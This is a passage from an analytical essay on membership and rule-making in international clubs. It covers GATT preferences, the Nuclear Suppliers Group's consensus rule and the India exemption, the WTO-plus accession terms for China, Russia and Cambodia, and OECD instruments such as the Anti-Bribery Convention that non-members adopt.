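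Preferences probably increased trade, which gives some support to Prebisch's programme, but by much less than Rose's estimate implies. The schemes left out many of the goods that poor countries were best at making, and Toye cites estimates that the schemes added as little as 1.5 per cent to beneficiaries' total trade. Rich countries may also have given preferences to countries they would have traded with heavily anyway, for reasons the model does not capture.

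Subramanian and Wei (2007), in *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly but Unevenly*, revised the same method and separated members by how much they had opened their markets. They estimated that the system had raised world trade by about 120 per cent, with most of the gain going to industrial countries that had bargained actively over tariffs. Trade grew more when both partners had cut their barriers than when only one had, and not at all in sectors that governments kept protected.

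Rose's average therefore probably combined members that had liberalised a lot with others that had barely done so. This may also help explain why Bearce and colleagues found that the effect of shared GATT membership faded as more countries joined. They blamed the consensus rule, but many of the countries that joined in the 1960s had taken on few duties, so adding them would have lowered the average effect under any voting rule.

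Critics argue that lighter duties left poor members with nothing to bargain with. A country that offered no tariff cuts could still benefit from deals between large traders, but it had little influence over which goods those deals covered, and rich countries kept their barriers to clothing and food. Subramanian and Wei's findings fit this argument but can't show what poor countries would have gained by offering more.

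The exemptions probably don't deserve all the blame, because rich countries were already restricting cotton textiles and farm goods before Part IV existed, when GATT's rules still expected developing countries to offer concessions for the cuts they received. Most of these countries also had small markets, so cutting their tariffs would have gained them little in return. Defenders of the exemptions also argue that new industries needed time to grow before they could compete. Prebisch agreed, but he wanted the protection to fall as exports grew, and GATT's members never set a point at which it should.

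The critics' best evidence is the Uruguay Round. Rich countries agreed to phase out their textile quotas only in a package that also bound developing countries to rules on patents and services. This suggests that the exemptions had reduced the bargaining power of countries such as India and Brazil, whose markets were large enough to interest exporters. Small, poor members had much less to offer, so the lighter duties were probably worth more to them than the bargaining power they gave up.

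## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its consensus rule

Any supplier left outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group could undercut its controls, which gave the group a reason to grow that GATT and the OECD lacked. But the group decides by consensus, and a few governments have used this to hold up new rules and new members for years at a time.

### Seven suppliers and one holdout

When India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, some suppliers were already meeting in the Zangger Committee, which had begun work in 1971. The committee was deciding which exports should require IAEA inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France considered the treaty discriminatory and had not joined it. It also stayed out of the committee, so it could sell what the members withheld.

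That July, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff discussed a separate meeting of suppliers. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government files to trace what followed. The United States limited the first group to seven countries to make agreement more likely. France took part but refused to help create a formal institution or to tie its exports to the treaty.

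The seven soon agreed on a list of sensitive items and on most of the conditions for selling them. A buyer had to promise to protect the items physically and not to use them in a nuclear explosion. It also needed the supplier's permission to enrich uranium above 20 per cent in an imported plant.

The seven suppliers could not agree on how much inspectors should see. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only those that used imported goods. Without them, a country could import a reactor for an inspected site and work on weapons at an uninspected one. In September 1975 British officials counted four suppliers in favour and two more that would follow if France agreed, but France refused.

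The founders had largely settled the text before they let anyone else in. The United States supported adding the Netherlands, a partner in the enrichment company Urenco, but feared that newcomers would reopen the talks unless the guidelines came out first. The founders also considered Australia, which had uranium to sell, but inviting it for that reason would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. Eight more governments had joined by early 1978, when the IAEA published the guidelines.

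This order resembles sequential construction, except that the founders included France, the government least willing to accept the most important rule. They needed France because an agreement without it would have left a major supplier free to ignore the rules.

### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but France argued that another meeting would make developing countries think the suppliers were ganging up on them. US President Jimmy Carter cared most about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and his administration moved that question to a separate international study. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, told Stewart that the study had in effect shelved the dispute over inspections.

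Meanwhile Pakistan was buying industrial parts for its uranium enrichment programme. By 1976 British officials knew it might be looking for inverters, electrical devices with many ordinary uses that can also help run enrichment machines. The guidelines did not cover such dual-use goods. Britain restricted its own exports and in late 1978 set out to persuade other governments, one at a time, to do the same.

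It identified 11 countries to approach, but all except Austria had already accepted the group's guidelines, so adding members would have helped very little. The suppliers had no rule on dual-use goods and no meeting at which to write one.

The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War led the group to meet again. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had diverted imported dual-use goods to the programme. In the same year, France decided to join the treaty and told other suppliers that it would accept full-scope safeguards.

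At Warsaw in April 1992, members finally required buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept full-scope safeguards, and adopted guidelines for dual-use goods. A member that refuses to sell a dual-use item now tells the others, which must consult it before approving a similar sale.

The group had grown from 7 members to 27 by then, and its rules became much more demanding. France, a founder, had held back stricter rules, and once it changed its position, none of the 20 later members blocked them. Most members had already announced some form of the inspection requirement, so the new rule required less change from them than it would have in 1975.

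### How the group reached 48 members

The joining dates in the IAEA document produce the following totals.

| Period | Governments that joined | Members at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Seven founders | 7 |
| 1976 to January 1978 | Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland | 15 |
| February 1978 to 1991 | Australia, Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Spain | 27, after German unification |
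| 1992 to 2000 | Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Cyprus, Latvia, New Zealand, Slovenia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine | 39, after Czechoslovakia split |
| 2001 to 2005 | China, Croatia, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Malta | 45 |
| 2006 to 2013 | Iceland, Mexico, Serbia | 48 |

Twelve governments joined between 1978 and 1990, when the full group was not meeting. After 1992, six former Soviet republics besides Russia joined. Moscow could no longer police exports from these countries as it had in the 1980s. It had then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water, which is used in some reactors, in amounts just below the reporting threshold.

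The spread of technology also pushed the group to grow. Hibbs (2016) notes in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* that fewer than a dozen countries could make the controlled items in the late 1970s. In 2011 one member government estimated that 110 countries could supply the dual-use goods, and more than half of them were outside the group.

Members consider an applicant's ability to supply listed items, its export laws and its treaty membership. They also consider whether it follows the guidelines and supports wider efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A country can count as a supplier even if the items only pass through it, and a treaty creating a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone can take the place of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

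France, one of the founders, would have failed the treaty factor for the group's first 17 years, until it joined the treaty in August 1992. In the 1970s some members wanted to admit other suppliers from outside the treaty, partly to show developing countries that the group was not a cartel. All 48 members now belong to the treaty, and late joiners are assessed on the admission factors the group published in 1997, including the one France would have failed. Hibbs points out that these are factors to weigh, not strict criteria, so failing one does not formally rule a country out.

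### The exemption for India

In 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear trade. India could not meet the 1992 rule because it had nuclear weapons and facilities closed to inspectors, so Washington needed every member to accept an exception. It first considered setting criteria that India would have to meet. Then the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell India nuclear equipment, insisted on an exception for India alone, with no criteria, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

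Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last governments to hold out. China called for "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean that the group should consider Pakistan's interests equally. The United States put diplomatic pressure on several of the objectors, and in September 2008 the group, which then had 45 members, granted the exemption by consensus.

India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It would also sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It had also agreed to follow the group's guidelines and support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. The exemption covers only exports to inspected civilian facilities, and members discuss nuclear trade with India at each regular meeting.

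The exemption's defenders thought it was overdue. They argued that India already had an advanced nuclear industry despite decades of restrictions, and that inspecting its civilian sites was better than inspecting very little. Critics replied that 185 states had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty, partly in return for civilian technology, and that India now got the technology while keeping its weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) argued that members should at least have made India formally accept the duties of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises.

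The critics were right that members gave up a general rule for one country. Inspectors gained access to more sites, but India already had a moratorium on testing. Washington had to win over every objector because the group decides by consensus, but that requirement could not protect the rule once the objectors were unwilling to resist American pressure. This fits the view that members bend rules for friends, although France and Russia also hoped to sell reactors.

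### Sales that other members could not stop

China did not ask the group for an exemption. When it joined in May 2004, it had already sold Pakistan two reactors for a site at Chashma. It told the other members it would keep supplying fuel for them, but did not mention plans to sell more. In 2006 Pakistani officials said more reactors would follow, and China would announce them only after India and the United States had approved their own agreement.

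China disclosed two more reactors for Chashma in 2010. Pakistan did not have full-scope safeguards, but the 1992 rule exempted existing supply agreements, and China argued that an earlier nuclear pact with Pakistan covered the new reactors. The United States formally disputed this, and other members objected that the pact was not a supply agreement (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). China never produced a contract to settle the matter.

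Russia had set the example in the 1990s, when it justified selling power reactors to India by citing a 1988 agreement between the two countries. The United States asked to see a commercial contract, but Russia did not provide one, and the sale went ahead.

The consensus rule did not help here, because each government licenses its own exporters and nobody checks whether it has applied the guidelines correctly. A member needs everyone's agreement to change the guidelines, but it can act on its own interpretation of them even if almost every other member disagrees. By 2017 the group had stopped actively pursuing the dispute, and China had expanded its work in Pakistan to a site at Karachi.

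The United States may now be weakening a rule it promoted. In 2011, after years of American diplomacy, members tightened the conditions for exporting enrichment technology, which now include a requirement that the buyer's country have an Additional Protocol. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement that could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium up to 20 per cent and does not require it to adopt the protocol. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) warns that this could damage the credibility of the group's guidelines. The guidelines govern exports, however, so the United States would most clearly breach them if it supplied enrichment equipment or technology while Saudi Arabia still had no protocol.

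### Why India is still outside

The United States announced in 2010 that it would support India's membership. India formally applied in May 2016 and argued that its promises under the Paris climate agreement made the matter more urgent, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*. Pakistan applied soon afterwards. The Obama administration pushed for a decision on India before it left office, and Russia, France, Britain and Australia also backed India's bid.

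China led the opposition to India's membership. Dawn's *More talks needed to build consensus on Nuclear Suppliers Group, says China* (2016) reported in June that diplomats also named New Zealand, Turkey, South Africa and Austria as opponents. The Express Tribune quoted China's negotiator, Wang Qun, as calling membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty "a pillar, not something that China set". India could join the treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons, which it will not do.

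China probably had other reasons for opposing India's membership. By 2015 it was telling members it would not support India while the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports. Some members and Indian diplomats believed China mainly wanted to hold back a rival. One participant in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's talks suggested membership would strengthen India's case for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. By the end of 2016 the United States may have worn down nearly all the other opponents, but China's refusal was enough to keep India out.

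Members also had to consider that whichever of India and Pakistan entered first could block the other indefinitely. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, got India to agree in principle that it would not block Pakistan later, but China still refused. Even if China had accepted the bargain, India would have gained a veto on admission, and the other members would have had to trust its promise not to use it against Pakistan.

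Several proposals would replace this bargaining with common conditions for states outside the treaty. A 2011 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment listed 14 conditions. An applicant would have to take on the main duties of the recognised nuclear-weapon states, open any new nuclear facility outside its existing military sites to possible inspection, and export only to non-nuclear states that accept full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol. It would also have to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, but its ratification would take effect only when the United States and China ratified too. Carnegie acknowledged that existing members might not meet all 14 conditions.

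Hibbs wanted members to set benchmarks for every applicant outside the treaty. He thought that a decision about India alone would encourage governments to argue from interests unrelated to nuclear exports. But the group would have to adopt the benchmarks by consensus, so a government determined to exclude India could block any that India might meet.

Little had changed by 2026. In January CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, named the consensus rule, China, some European states and India's position outside the treaty as the obstacles to India's membership. In May *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered on behalf of the group's chair, reviewed the group's recent work without mentioning India's application. India was still seeking support in June, when Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid (India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive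 approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

India's supporters argue that suppliers need a country with its capabilities inside the group. Members tell one another which buyers they have refused, and an outsider might sell to one of those buyers without knowing about the refusal. India could also more easily abandon its promise to follow the group's guidelines if it had no membership to lose.

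Opponents answer that admitting India would add little control, because India already follows the guidelines and has most of the trading benefits of membership. They also argue that admission would give one more government the power to block decisions, and would reward a country for building weapons outside the treaty. For now the opponents seem to have the better argument on control of supply, since India is bound by much the same promises either way. Their case would weaken if India became a large exporter of reactors or enrichment equipment.

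### Whether a larger group controls supply better

Enlargement probably made it harder for buyers to find an uncontrolled source. When Britain was trying to stop the sale of inverters in 1978, it decided not to approach some other countries that might make them, including Spain, South Korea, South Africa, Brazil and China. All five have since joined the group and accepted controls on dual-use goods. Nobody can count the sales that these controls prevented, but according to the IAEA document, almost all the exports members have refused were for countries with uninspected nuclear programmes.

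Joining the group can do little to change a government's behaviour when it has strong reasons to sell. China exported reactors to Pakistan before it joined and continued afterwards. Membership obliged it to justify the later sales, which gave other governments a basis for challenging them, but the challenge failed.

The group has also spread its rules without admitting more states. Since 2004 the UN Security Council has required every country to control exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction, and many outsiders copy the group's lists to meet that duty. Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have formally declared that they follow the guidelines. This gives them no vote or veto, and the group does not check whether they comply.

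The main benefit of membership is information from other members, which is harder to share in a larger and more divided group. Reitmann reports that exchanges have declined as tensions between members have grown, because governments are reluctant to give sensitive information to rivals. The IAEA has long wanted the group's records of refused exports, which could help its inspectors detect a secret weapons programme. Some members worry about the commercial secrets in those records, and the group has not reached the consensus it needs to release the records.

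## Stricter entry terms for China, Russia and other late joiners

WTO members have repeatedly said they want the organisation to include every economy, according to the WTO's *Accession in Perspective*, but they have made entry much harder than it was under GATT. Since GATT's easy route for former colonies closed at the end of 1994, every applicant has had to negotiate with the existing members. The WTO lists 38 members that joined this way, and many of them accepted "WTO-plus" terms, which are duties beyond those existing members had accepted.

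### How an applicant negotiates its entry

Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement lets a government join "on terms to be agreed" with the members. The article does not define those terms, so members decide what to ask for (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, *Committing to Grow*, 2024).

As under GATT, the applicant describes its trade policies and answers written questions from a working party, which any member can join. The questioning continues until the two sides agree on terms. Working parties have had between 17 and 62 members, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States have sat on all of them. The questions can lead to reforms. For example, after members repeatedly asked Comoros about its state monopoly on importing rice, its government abolished it in June 2023. Comoros joined the following year.

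Meanwhile the applicant negotiates tariffs and access for foreign service firms with each interested member separately. WTO staff combine the results into lists that apply to all members, so each product gets the lowest tariff ceiling that any member obtained. If an applicant promises Australia that its tariff on beef will never exceed 12 per cent, and promises Brazil 10 per cent, the 10 per cent ceiling covers beef from every member.

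The lists, the working party's report and an entry protocol form one package, which in practice needs consensus to pass. Brotto and colleagues found that newcomers took 9.3 years on average from application to entry. The Kyrgyz Republic took less than three years and Seychelles almost twenty.

Existing members have most of the bargaining power. They already have guaranteed access to one another's markets and usually lose little by waiting, while the applicant has no such guarantee. In an ordinary trade round both sides cut tariffs, but in entry talks only the applicant makes new concessions.

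A single member can also cause a long delay. Mexico was the last member to reach a bilateral deal with China. Georgia, with an economy less than a hundredth the size of Russia's, held up Russia's entry until November 2011, when the two agreed on how to monitor trade through Georgia's breakaway regions. Switzerland helped with Russia's talks (WTO, 2015).

Another source of pressure is that the WTO, unlike GATT, lets a member negotiate tariffs with a newcomer and still refuse to apply the agreements to it, as the United States did with Mongolia, Georgia and the Kyrgyz Republic (Tang and Wei, 2008, *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*).

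Once they are members, late joiners can use the same power over new applicants. Kazakhstan joined the WTO in 2015 after 19 years of talks. In October 2026 Uzbekistan finished negotiating with Kazakhstan over its own entry, according to ПРАЙМ's *Узбекистан и Казахстан завершили переговоры о вступлении в ВТО* (2026).

### What China accepted in 2001

China was a founder of GATT, but its Nationalist government withdrew in 1950 after losing the mainland. Beijing asked to resume membership in July 1986, according to the working party report reproduced by the US Commerce Department's Enforcement and Compliance unit. China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, on terms far stricter than those of the other founders. Its protocol, the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), contains many "WTO-plus" duties, which go beyond the standard WTO agreements, while earlier newcomers had accepted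 very few.

Section 15 concerns anti-dumping duties. A country can impose these when a foreign firm charges less for its exports than it does at home and this harms the country's own producers. The duty covers the gap between the two prices. Suppose a Chinese firm sells a bicycle for $100 both at home and abroad. Under the ordinary method, there is no dumping. But Section 15 let the importing country disregard Chinese prices unless the producers could show that their industry operated under market conditions. If a similar bicycle cost $140 in a country chosen for comparison, the importing country could find a $40 gap and charge a 40 per cent duty.

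The provision that let importing countries disregard China's prices expired in December 2016, after 15 years, but it was unclear whether the rest of section 15 expired with it. China argued that importing countries now had to use its prices, and the European Union and the United States disagreed. China brought a case against the EU, but in 2019 it asked the panel to suspend its work, and the case lapsed a year later without a ruling.

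Section 16 let members restrict imports of a Chinese product if they were rising fast enough to cause "market disruption". Under the WTO's ordinary safeguard rules, a government must show serious injury to its producers and normally has to restrict imports from all countries. Section 16 required "material injury", a lower standard, and allowed restrictions on China alone. If China's exports had risen in absolute terms, China had to wait three years before it could retaliate. In 2009 the United States used the section to add a 35 per cent tariff on Chinese tyres, and China lost its legal challenge. The tariff fell in later years, and the section expired in December 2013.

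Section 18 required WTO bodies to review China's compliance every year for eight years, and a final time by the tenth. Other members had their trade policies reviewed every two to six years, depending on how much they traded. But the yearly reviews could produce only recommendations, and China could use them to raise complaints about other members' promises to it.

Section 11.3 has no expiry date. It requires China to abolish all taxes on exports, except those on 84 products listed in an annex and charges that GATT allows as fees for services. GATT lets members tax exports as they like unless they have promised otherwise. Governments sometimes use these taxes to keep raw materials cheap for their own manufacturers.

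### The raw materials and rare earths disputes

In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged China's limits on exports of nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke and zinc. China defended some of its export duties as a way to conserve scarce resources or reduce pollution. Article XX of GATT allows members to break other GATT rules for such reasons if they meet certain conditions.

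The Appellate Body ruled in January 2012 that China could not use this defence for export duties, because section 11.3 mentions two exceptions and Article XX is not one of them. In a 2009 dispute over imported books and films, it had let China invoke Article XX because the clause at issue, section 5.1 of the protocol, begins by preserving China's "right to regulate trade in a manner consistent with the WTO Agreement". Section 11.3 has no similar wording, so China's access to an important exception depended on how negotiators had drafted each clause.

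The United States, the EU and Japan brought a second case against China in 2012, over rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. At the time, China mined most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China lost again in 2014, although one of the three panellists thought Article XX should apply. It ended its export quotas on these materials in January 2015 and its export duties that May.

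The quotas and the duties raised different questions of fairness. GATT restricts export quotas for all members, and China could invoke Article XX to defend its quotas but failed to show that they met the conditions. It lost on the duties because of a promise that does not bind founders. India, a founder, had made no such promise and was charging a 30 per cent duty on iron ore exports when the Appellate Body ruled against China in 2012.

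### Russia and Cambodia

Russia began the process of joining the WTO in June 1993 and became its 156th member in August 2012, according to ITC, a joint agency of the United Nations and the WTO. The working party on Russia's accession met 31 times. Russia agreed to limit its tariffs to an average of 7.8 per cent and made commitments in 116 branches of services.

Russia's terms were strict but in some ways more equal than China's. Russia fixed its export duties on more than 700 categories of goods but did not have to abolish them all, according to *Russian WTO Accession Terms Published* (Tax News, 2011). It also put these limits in its GATT tariff schedule, which gives it a stronger claim to the Article XX exceptions. The United States and the EU had both recognised Russia as a market economy in 2002, and its protocol has no equivalent of China's sections 15 and 16.

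Ten days after joining the WTO, Russia introduced a recycling fee on vehicles that exempted most domestic producers. It extended the fee to them in 2014, after the EU and Japan complained. Nineteen years of negotiation over Russia's entry had not prevented the unequal fee, but membership gave other governments a way to challenge it.

Cambodia never used GATT's route for former colonies because, according to Tang and Wei, it was reluctant to ask France to sponsor it. It applied in December 1994 and joined the WTO in October 2004, when it was one of the world's poorest countries. It had to cap every tariff, at an average of about 19 per cent. It also agreed to protect intellectual property fully by 2007, years before existing members of similar income had to.

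Cambodia might have kept more freedom to set its tariffs if it had joined earlier, as Bangladesh did. Both countries are poor and export clothing, but Bangladesh has ceilings on only about a sixth of its tariffs, and those ceilings average more than 150 per cent.

| Member | Years from application to entry | Special commitments at entry to the WTO | Average tariff ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15 | 147 | 10% |
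| Russia | 19 | 163 | 7.8% |
| Cambodia | 10 | 29 | 19% |
| United States | Founder of GATT | None | 3% |
| Brazil | Founder of GATT | None | 31% |
| India | Founder of GATT | None | About 50% |
| Bangladesh | Less than 1, to join GATT in 1972 | None | Over 150%, on a sixth of goods |

The number of commitments is a rough measure, because one commitment may require a new legal system for patents and another only a yearly report. Tariff ceilings are easier to compare. In 2001 China accepted a ceiling about a third as high as Brazil's, although its income per head was only about a third of Brazil's. Original members accepted the WTO's general agreements in 1995 but did not have to make a list of special promises as well.

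### Why some newcomers got harder terms

China's terms reflected both its size and the role of the state in its economy. Vietnam, another communist state, joined in 2007 and accepted a price comparison clause like section 15, which lasted until the end of 2018. But its terms had nothing like section 16, probably because members had less to fear from a surge in its exports.

Alliances seem to have mattered less in the entry negotiations than in deciding who applied. Saudi Arabia, a close partner of the United States, applied in 1993, the same year as Russia, and joined almost seven years before it, but still had to negotiate for 12 years. Wong and Yu studied 48 negotiated entries in *Democracy and Accession to GATT/WTO* and found that democracies took about a year less than other states. Members may trust democracies more, but democracies' economies may also have already met more of the rules.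 Once other factors were taken into account, larger economies entered faster, so China's and Russia's long waits were not typical of large applicants.

The record partly supports the view that clubs demand policy changes before entry. But the WTO held some newcomers to stricter standards than some existing members met. India and Brazil, for example, helped judge applicants whose tariff ceilings would be far below their own. The case for inviting most states at the start assumes that reluctant states can take on lighter duties, whereas in the WTO the states that joined early often have the lightest duties.

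### Easier terms for the poorest countries

Members ask less of the least developed countries. Brotto and colleagues found that these applicants answered an average of 589 questions and made 27 commitments, compared with 1,208 questions and 46 commitments for other applicants.

In 2002 WTO members agreed to restrain their demands on the poorest applicants. In 2012 they added benchmarks. These applicants should be able to keep average tariff ceilings of 50 per cent on farm goods and 35 per cent on most other goods, and members should not ask them to open more service industries than the poorest existing members have opened.

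Some countries have joined on much stricter terms despite these benchmarks. Liberia and Afghanistan both joined in 2016, with average tariff ceilings of about 27 and 13.5 per cent respectively. Their tariffs were already low, so the ceilings may have had little effect at first, but both countries gave up much of their freedom to raise tariffs later.

Ethiopia, which belongs to this group, applied to join the WTO in 2003. By its eighth working party meeting, in November 2026, it had signed 11 of 17 bilateral market-access deals, according to the WTO (2026). It was still carrying out reforms on intellectual property, export taxes and other trade charges, and members had until 8 December to send more questions. Ethiopia's trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, told them that membership would legally bind the country to its reforms and guard against "policy reversal". Some governments therefore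 want strict terms because they make domestic reforms harder to undo.

Uzbekistan is not in the least developed group and has had a harder negotiation over farm subsidies. WTO rules exempt some farm support if it stays below a set share of the value of production, normally 10 per cent for developing countries and 5 per cent for rich ones. China and Kazakhstan both had to accept 8.5 per cent. Uzbekistan wants the full 10 per cent, according to UZA's *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). By early October it had completed talks with 33 members but had also received more than 150 new written questions since July. Members had agreed nine of the commitment paragraphs in its draft report and were still working on the wording for state-owned firms, prices and subsidies. In November the chair of the working party said members' general support now had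 to become "concrete agreements".

### Whether strict terms raised growth

Tang and Wei tested whether demanding entry talks helped the countries that went through them. They compared how growth changed around entry in developing countries that joined GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001 with how it changed in other developing countries over the same years. Some of the newcomers had negotiated their entry and others had used GATT's easy route for former colonies, so Tang and Wei could also compare these two groups.

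Of the 25 countries that had negotiated, 18 grew faster after entry than before, compared with only 8 of the 17 former colonies with enough data. Three years after entry, the countries that had negotiated had raised their ratio of investment to output by about 18 per cent, while the former colonies had raised theirs by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent. Tang and Wei estimate that the faster growth lasted about five years and left the economies that had negotiated permanently 20 per cent larger.

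Governments that want reform may be more likely to apply, so their economies might have grown faster anyway. Tang and Wei therefore looked separately at the years after application and the years around entry. Growth rose after countries applied, the increase faded, and growth rose again as entry approached. The second rise suggests that entry had some effect of its own. More commitments also went with faster growth, particularly in countries with weak legal and regulatory systems. But this result came from only 15 countries, and Tang and Wei left China out of the main estimate because its 147 commitments were so far above the median of 27.

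The 20 per cent figure probably overstates what the terms alone achieved. Fourteen of the 25 countries were moving from central planning to markets, and many of them were also signing agreements with the European Union. Tang and Wei point out that these countries joined, on average, almost nine years after their political changes, and that growth also rose for the other newcomers. But the rise for those others was clearly significant only in the first two years.

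Brotto and colleagues studied the negotiating period, when applicants carry out most of the reforms. They measured progress by the share of members' questions that an applicant had answered. A country that would eventually answer 1,200 questions scored 0.5 after answering 600. They estimate that the negotiations raised growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, out of average growth of 5.2 per cent.

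This measure rises over time for every applicant, so it could also reflect an economic recovery. On average, the WTO-era applicants' economies had been shrinking by 2 per cent a year before they applied, and many were just emerging from the collapse of communism. Brotto and colleagues' further statistical tests support their result, but the tests can't fully separate the effect of the entry terms from everything else that changed in those years. Together, the two studies make it likely that negotiated reforms helped growth, but they don't show that members needed to ask for every WTO-plus term.

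### Whether the terms changed China

In January 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the World Trade Organization on the agreed terms, because those terms had not produced an open, market-oriented economy in China. Critics point to continuing subsidies, the power of state-owned firms and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology.

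The protocol covered all three. Section 7.3 bars China from making approval of imports or investments depend on technology transfer. But the United States concluded in 2018 that Chinese officials often pressed companies informally to transfer technology, which is hard to prove in a dispute. Section 10.2 makes it easier to challenge subsidies that go mainly to state-owned firms. It does less about cheap loans or materials that those firms supply to others, and in 2011 the Appellate Body ruled that state ownership alone does not make a firm part of the government under the subsidy rules.

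Others think the terms achieved a great deal. Karen Halverson, a legal scholar, argued that entry promoted economic and legal reform by making reforms hard to reverse. China cut its average tariff from 15.3 per cent in 2001 to 9.8 per cent by 2010, and its government said it had reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and regulations. It also removed the export duties on rare earths after losing the case. Many who stress these reforms also consider the terms unequal, because section 15 could raise duties on a Chinese firm even if it charged the same price everywhere, and section 11.3 took away a policy that other founders kept.

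Both sides have good evidence, because the terms worked much better for promises that members could check. China largely kept those, such as cutting a listed tariff or repealing a law. It also promised in section 9 to allow prices "to be determined by market forces", apart from a list of exceptions, but the protocol has no test for when a state-led economy has met that standard. Members had the most power to insist on such a test before China joined in December 2001. After that, they could hold yearly reviews that carried no penalty, or bring disputes one measure at a time.

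## How OECD rules reached countries that never joined

The OECD has admitted only four countries since mid-2016, but more than a hundred governments outside it now take part in its tax work. They can do so because a state can accept a single OECD legal instrument without applying for membership. Any state that accepts one, member or not, is called an adherent. Adherence gives excluded states an alternative to seeking full membership, which involves reviews by about 25 committees, and to founding a rival forum, as developing countries did with UNCTAD.

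### What an adherent accepts and what it can decide

A country outside the OECD can adhere to a single OECD instrument, which may be a binding treaty or a recommendation with no legal force. It takes on the duties in that instrument but gets no seat on the OECD Council, which adopts recommendations, sets the budget and admits members. It may get a seat on the narrower body that oversees the subject. Non-members have used three such arrangements, although one of them, the tax framework, is a forum with entry conditions rather than a single legal instrument.

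| Arrangement | What a non-member accepts | Who checks | Where it has a say | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 | A treaty duty to make bribery of foreign officials a crime | The other parties, in published reviews | The working group that runs the reviews | 46 parties, 8 of them outside the OECD |
| AI Principles, 2019 | A political commitment | Nobody rules on compliance | The Global Partnership on AI, if its members admit the country | 47 adherents in May 2024, including the European Union |
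| Inclusive Framework on tax, 2016 | Four minimum standards | The other members, in peer reviews | Tax talks that work by consensus | 148 members, 110 of them outside the OECD |

### The Anti-Bribery Convention

If firms from two countries bid to build a port in a third, and only one country punishes its firms for bribing foreign officials, those firms are at a disadvantage. American companies had complained of this since 1977, when the United States banned such bribes, and the US government pressed other exporting countries to adopt the same rule. OECD members therefore had a reason to include exporting countries outside the OECD, much as nuclear suppliers had a reason to include outside exporters. Five non-members signed the anti-bribery convention at the start: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia.

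The eight parties to the convention that are outside the OECD today are Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru, Romania, Russia and South Africa, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world’s largest economies are combatting* (2026). Ukraine joined the working group in December 2025 but has not yet finished joining the convention. The working group's 47 members account for over two-thirds of world exports.

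Non-members face the same checks as members. Reviewers visit each country, and the working group publishes a report whose findings no country can veto. In July 2026 the group commended Latvia's progress and found significant shortcomings in Slovakia's rules (Boguslawski, 2026, *OECD group's foreign bribery reports on Latvia, Slovakia highlight work to do*).

Between 1999 and the end of 2024, the parties convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings. They imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative cases. But 16 of the 46 parties had reported no sanctions of any kind. Only eight parties are not OECD members, so at least eight of those 16 are, which means weak enforcement is a problem among members as well as among countries that adopted the rule from outside.

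A party with few exporters may have few bribes to punish, so having no cases does not prove that a government ignores the convention. The OECD still treats gaps in enforcement as a failing, but its reviews can only embarrass a government and can't make its prosecutors bring a case. The number of people sanctioned in criminal cases fell from about 30 a year up to 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

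### The AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as a recommendation. Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to promote AI that respects human rights, is transparent and safe, and has someone accountable for it. The principles have no equivalent of the bribery reviews.

When the OECD revised its non-binding AI principles in May 2024, they had 47 adherents, made up of the 38 OECD members, the European Union and eight other governments. The bribery convention also has eight non-members, although one might expect a non-binding text to attract many more adherents than a treaty.

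The principles spread further in June 2019, when the G20 endorsed a version drawn from the OECD's text, weeks after the OECD adopted it. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa therefore endorsed wording from an organisation they did not belong to. They could have refused, because the G20 works by consensus, but they started from a finished text. They also promised little, since the G20's version is not binding either.

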